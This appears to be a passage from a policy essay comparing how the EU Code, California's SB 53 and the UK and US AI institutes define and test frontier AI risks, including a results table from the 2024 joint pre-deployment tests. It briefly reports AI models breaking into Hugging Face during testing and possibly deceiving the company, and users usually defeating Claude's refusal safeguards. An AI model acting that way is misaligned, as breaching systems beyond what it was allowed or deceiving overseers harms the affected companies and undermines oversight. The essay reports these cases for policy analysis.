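The last kind doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. The July break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deception, although lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived the company. The EU Code is simpler, because it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt or deceived.

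### The joint tests of 2024

Legislators can name a risk without testing for it, but a government institute that tests models has to choose actual tasks. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States jointly tested two models before release. They published the results in two reports from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute: *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

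In biology, the institutes tested whether a model could help with real research tasks that someone might misuse. In cybersecurity, they tested whether it could help attackers, especially by finding and exploiting flaws. In software and AI development, they tested whether it could do common engineering work on its own. They also tested whether users could get around Claude's safeguards. The figures in brackets are the scores of the best other model in each comparison.

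| Domain | Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | US multiple-choice questions on research tasks | Similar to other models; mostly well below experts | Similar to other models; mostly below experts |
| Cyber | 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber | Apprentice-level challenges from a set of 47 (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Software and AI development | Improving machine-learning models, where 100% matches the best human result (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
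| Software and AI development | Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Software and AI development | General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards | Known and newly developed ways around refusals | Usually defeated | Not tested |

o1's clearest advance was on the American cyber challenges. It solved 18 of the 40, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved, while the next best model solved 14. But it did worse than Claude on the British challenges, so the results did not show that it was better at cyber tasks overall.

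Small differences in the table mean little. In the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the same version of Claude scored 46 per cent on the British apprentice-level tasks, ten points more than a month earlier. In biology, the choice of tools mattered more than the choice of model. In their study of Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it did worse than human experts on most kinds of question, but outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had access to biological software.

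The institutes compared each new model with models that the public could already use. This comparison helps show what a release would add, but not how small advances accumulate. The institutes set no level at which a developer should hold a model back, and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe to release.

Even within a domain, the tests covered only part of the subject. The British institute had identified nine kinds of cyber skill, but its assessment of o1 left out social engineering, writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure. It also withheld its biology results. Governments can, however, call on people that companies can't easily hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

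### New names and new priorities

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He gave priority to demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contained back doors or could spread malign foreign influence. A model's country of origin thus became a factor in the institute's work, though it is not one in the companies' lists.

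Much of the earlier testing continued under the new names. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both bodies looked for weaknesses in the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models' release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's evaluations as spanning "multiple security-critical domains", with cyber first among them.

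In 2026, the British institute tested models on simulated company networks, and some of its researchers took part in the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders. Persuasion wasn't among the examples the government gave when it renamed the institute, so those examples didn't cover everything its staff would study. CAISI's founding mandate lists narrower domains and has no separate entry for automated AI research, which its predecessor had tested in both joint exercises.

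### Negotiation, legislation and ministerial choice

The EU Code's authority comes from negotiation. Developers, campaigners and scientists could comment on it, and developers could then decide whether to sign. This probably made the list more practical, because developers could point out duties they couldn't carry out, but it also gave them a chance to weaken the rules they would have to follow. The drafters, who acknowledged "difficult trade-offs", chose Europe's worst risks as experts appointed by the Commission, not as elected representatives.

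California's legislators can claim a more direct mandate, and they left a public record of their choices, including the change from 100 casualties to 50. A vote settles the political question of how much harm the state considers catastrophic, but it doesn't make either number scientifically correct.

A minister who changes an institute's priorities also acts for an elected government, but doesn't need a public consultation or a vote on the new list. The institutes also have less power over developers. In the joint tests, they relied on access the companies had agreed to give and had no authority to stop a release. Letting a minister choose is easier to justify for research priorities than for rules that companies must obey.

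### Quiet removals and slow changes

The best argument for a legal list is that a company can't drop an inconvenient risk on its own. OpenAI brought back a heading for manipulation after Europe listed that risk, and would find it hard to remove the heading again while it remained a signatory. California also requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Google's and Anthropic's change logs, by contrast, have omitted some additions and removals.

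A legal list can keep companies from dropping a risk domain, but it does less to ensure that they test for it rigorously. OpenAI's entry for manipulation has no thresholds, and a company could treat any unwelcome domain the same way. California gives companies one reason to do so, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that promises only further research is much less likely to face a penalty than one that promises a precise test and fails to carry it out. The AI Office could counter this in Europe by insisting on measurable tiers.

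The main argument against legal lists is that they change too slowly. SB 53 took almost nine months to get from introduction to enactment, and the Code took about as long to draft. From 2027, a California agency must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding a risk to that definition would take another law. A two-year review cycle for the Code would also be slow compared with progress in AI. In February 2026, the British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 34 times as long after two years.

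That pace is a bigger problem for tests than for broad headings such as cyber, which has outlasted several sets of exercises. Europe's list included loss of control a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no such heading. The Code and SB 53 both let developers set thresholds, which they can revise much faster than a legislature could. This keeps the rules up to date, but a company can also weaken a domain by raising its threshold, and someone at the AI Office or in California has to notice the change.
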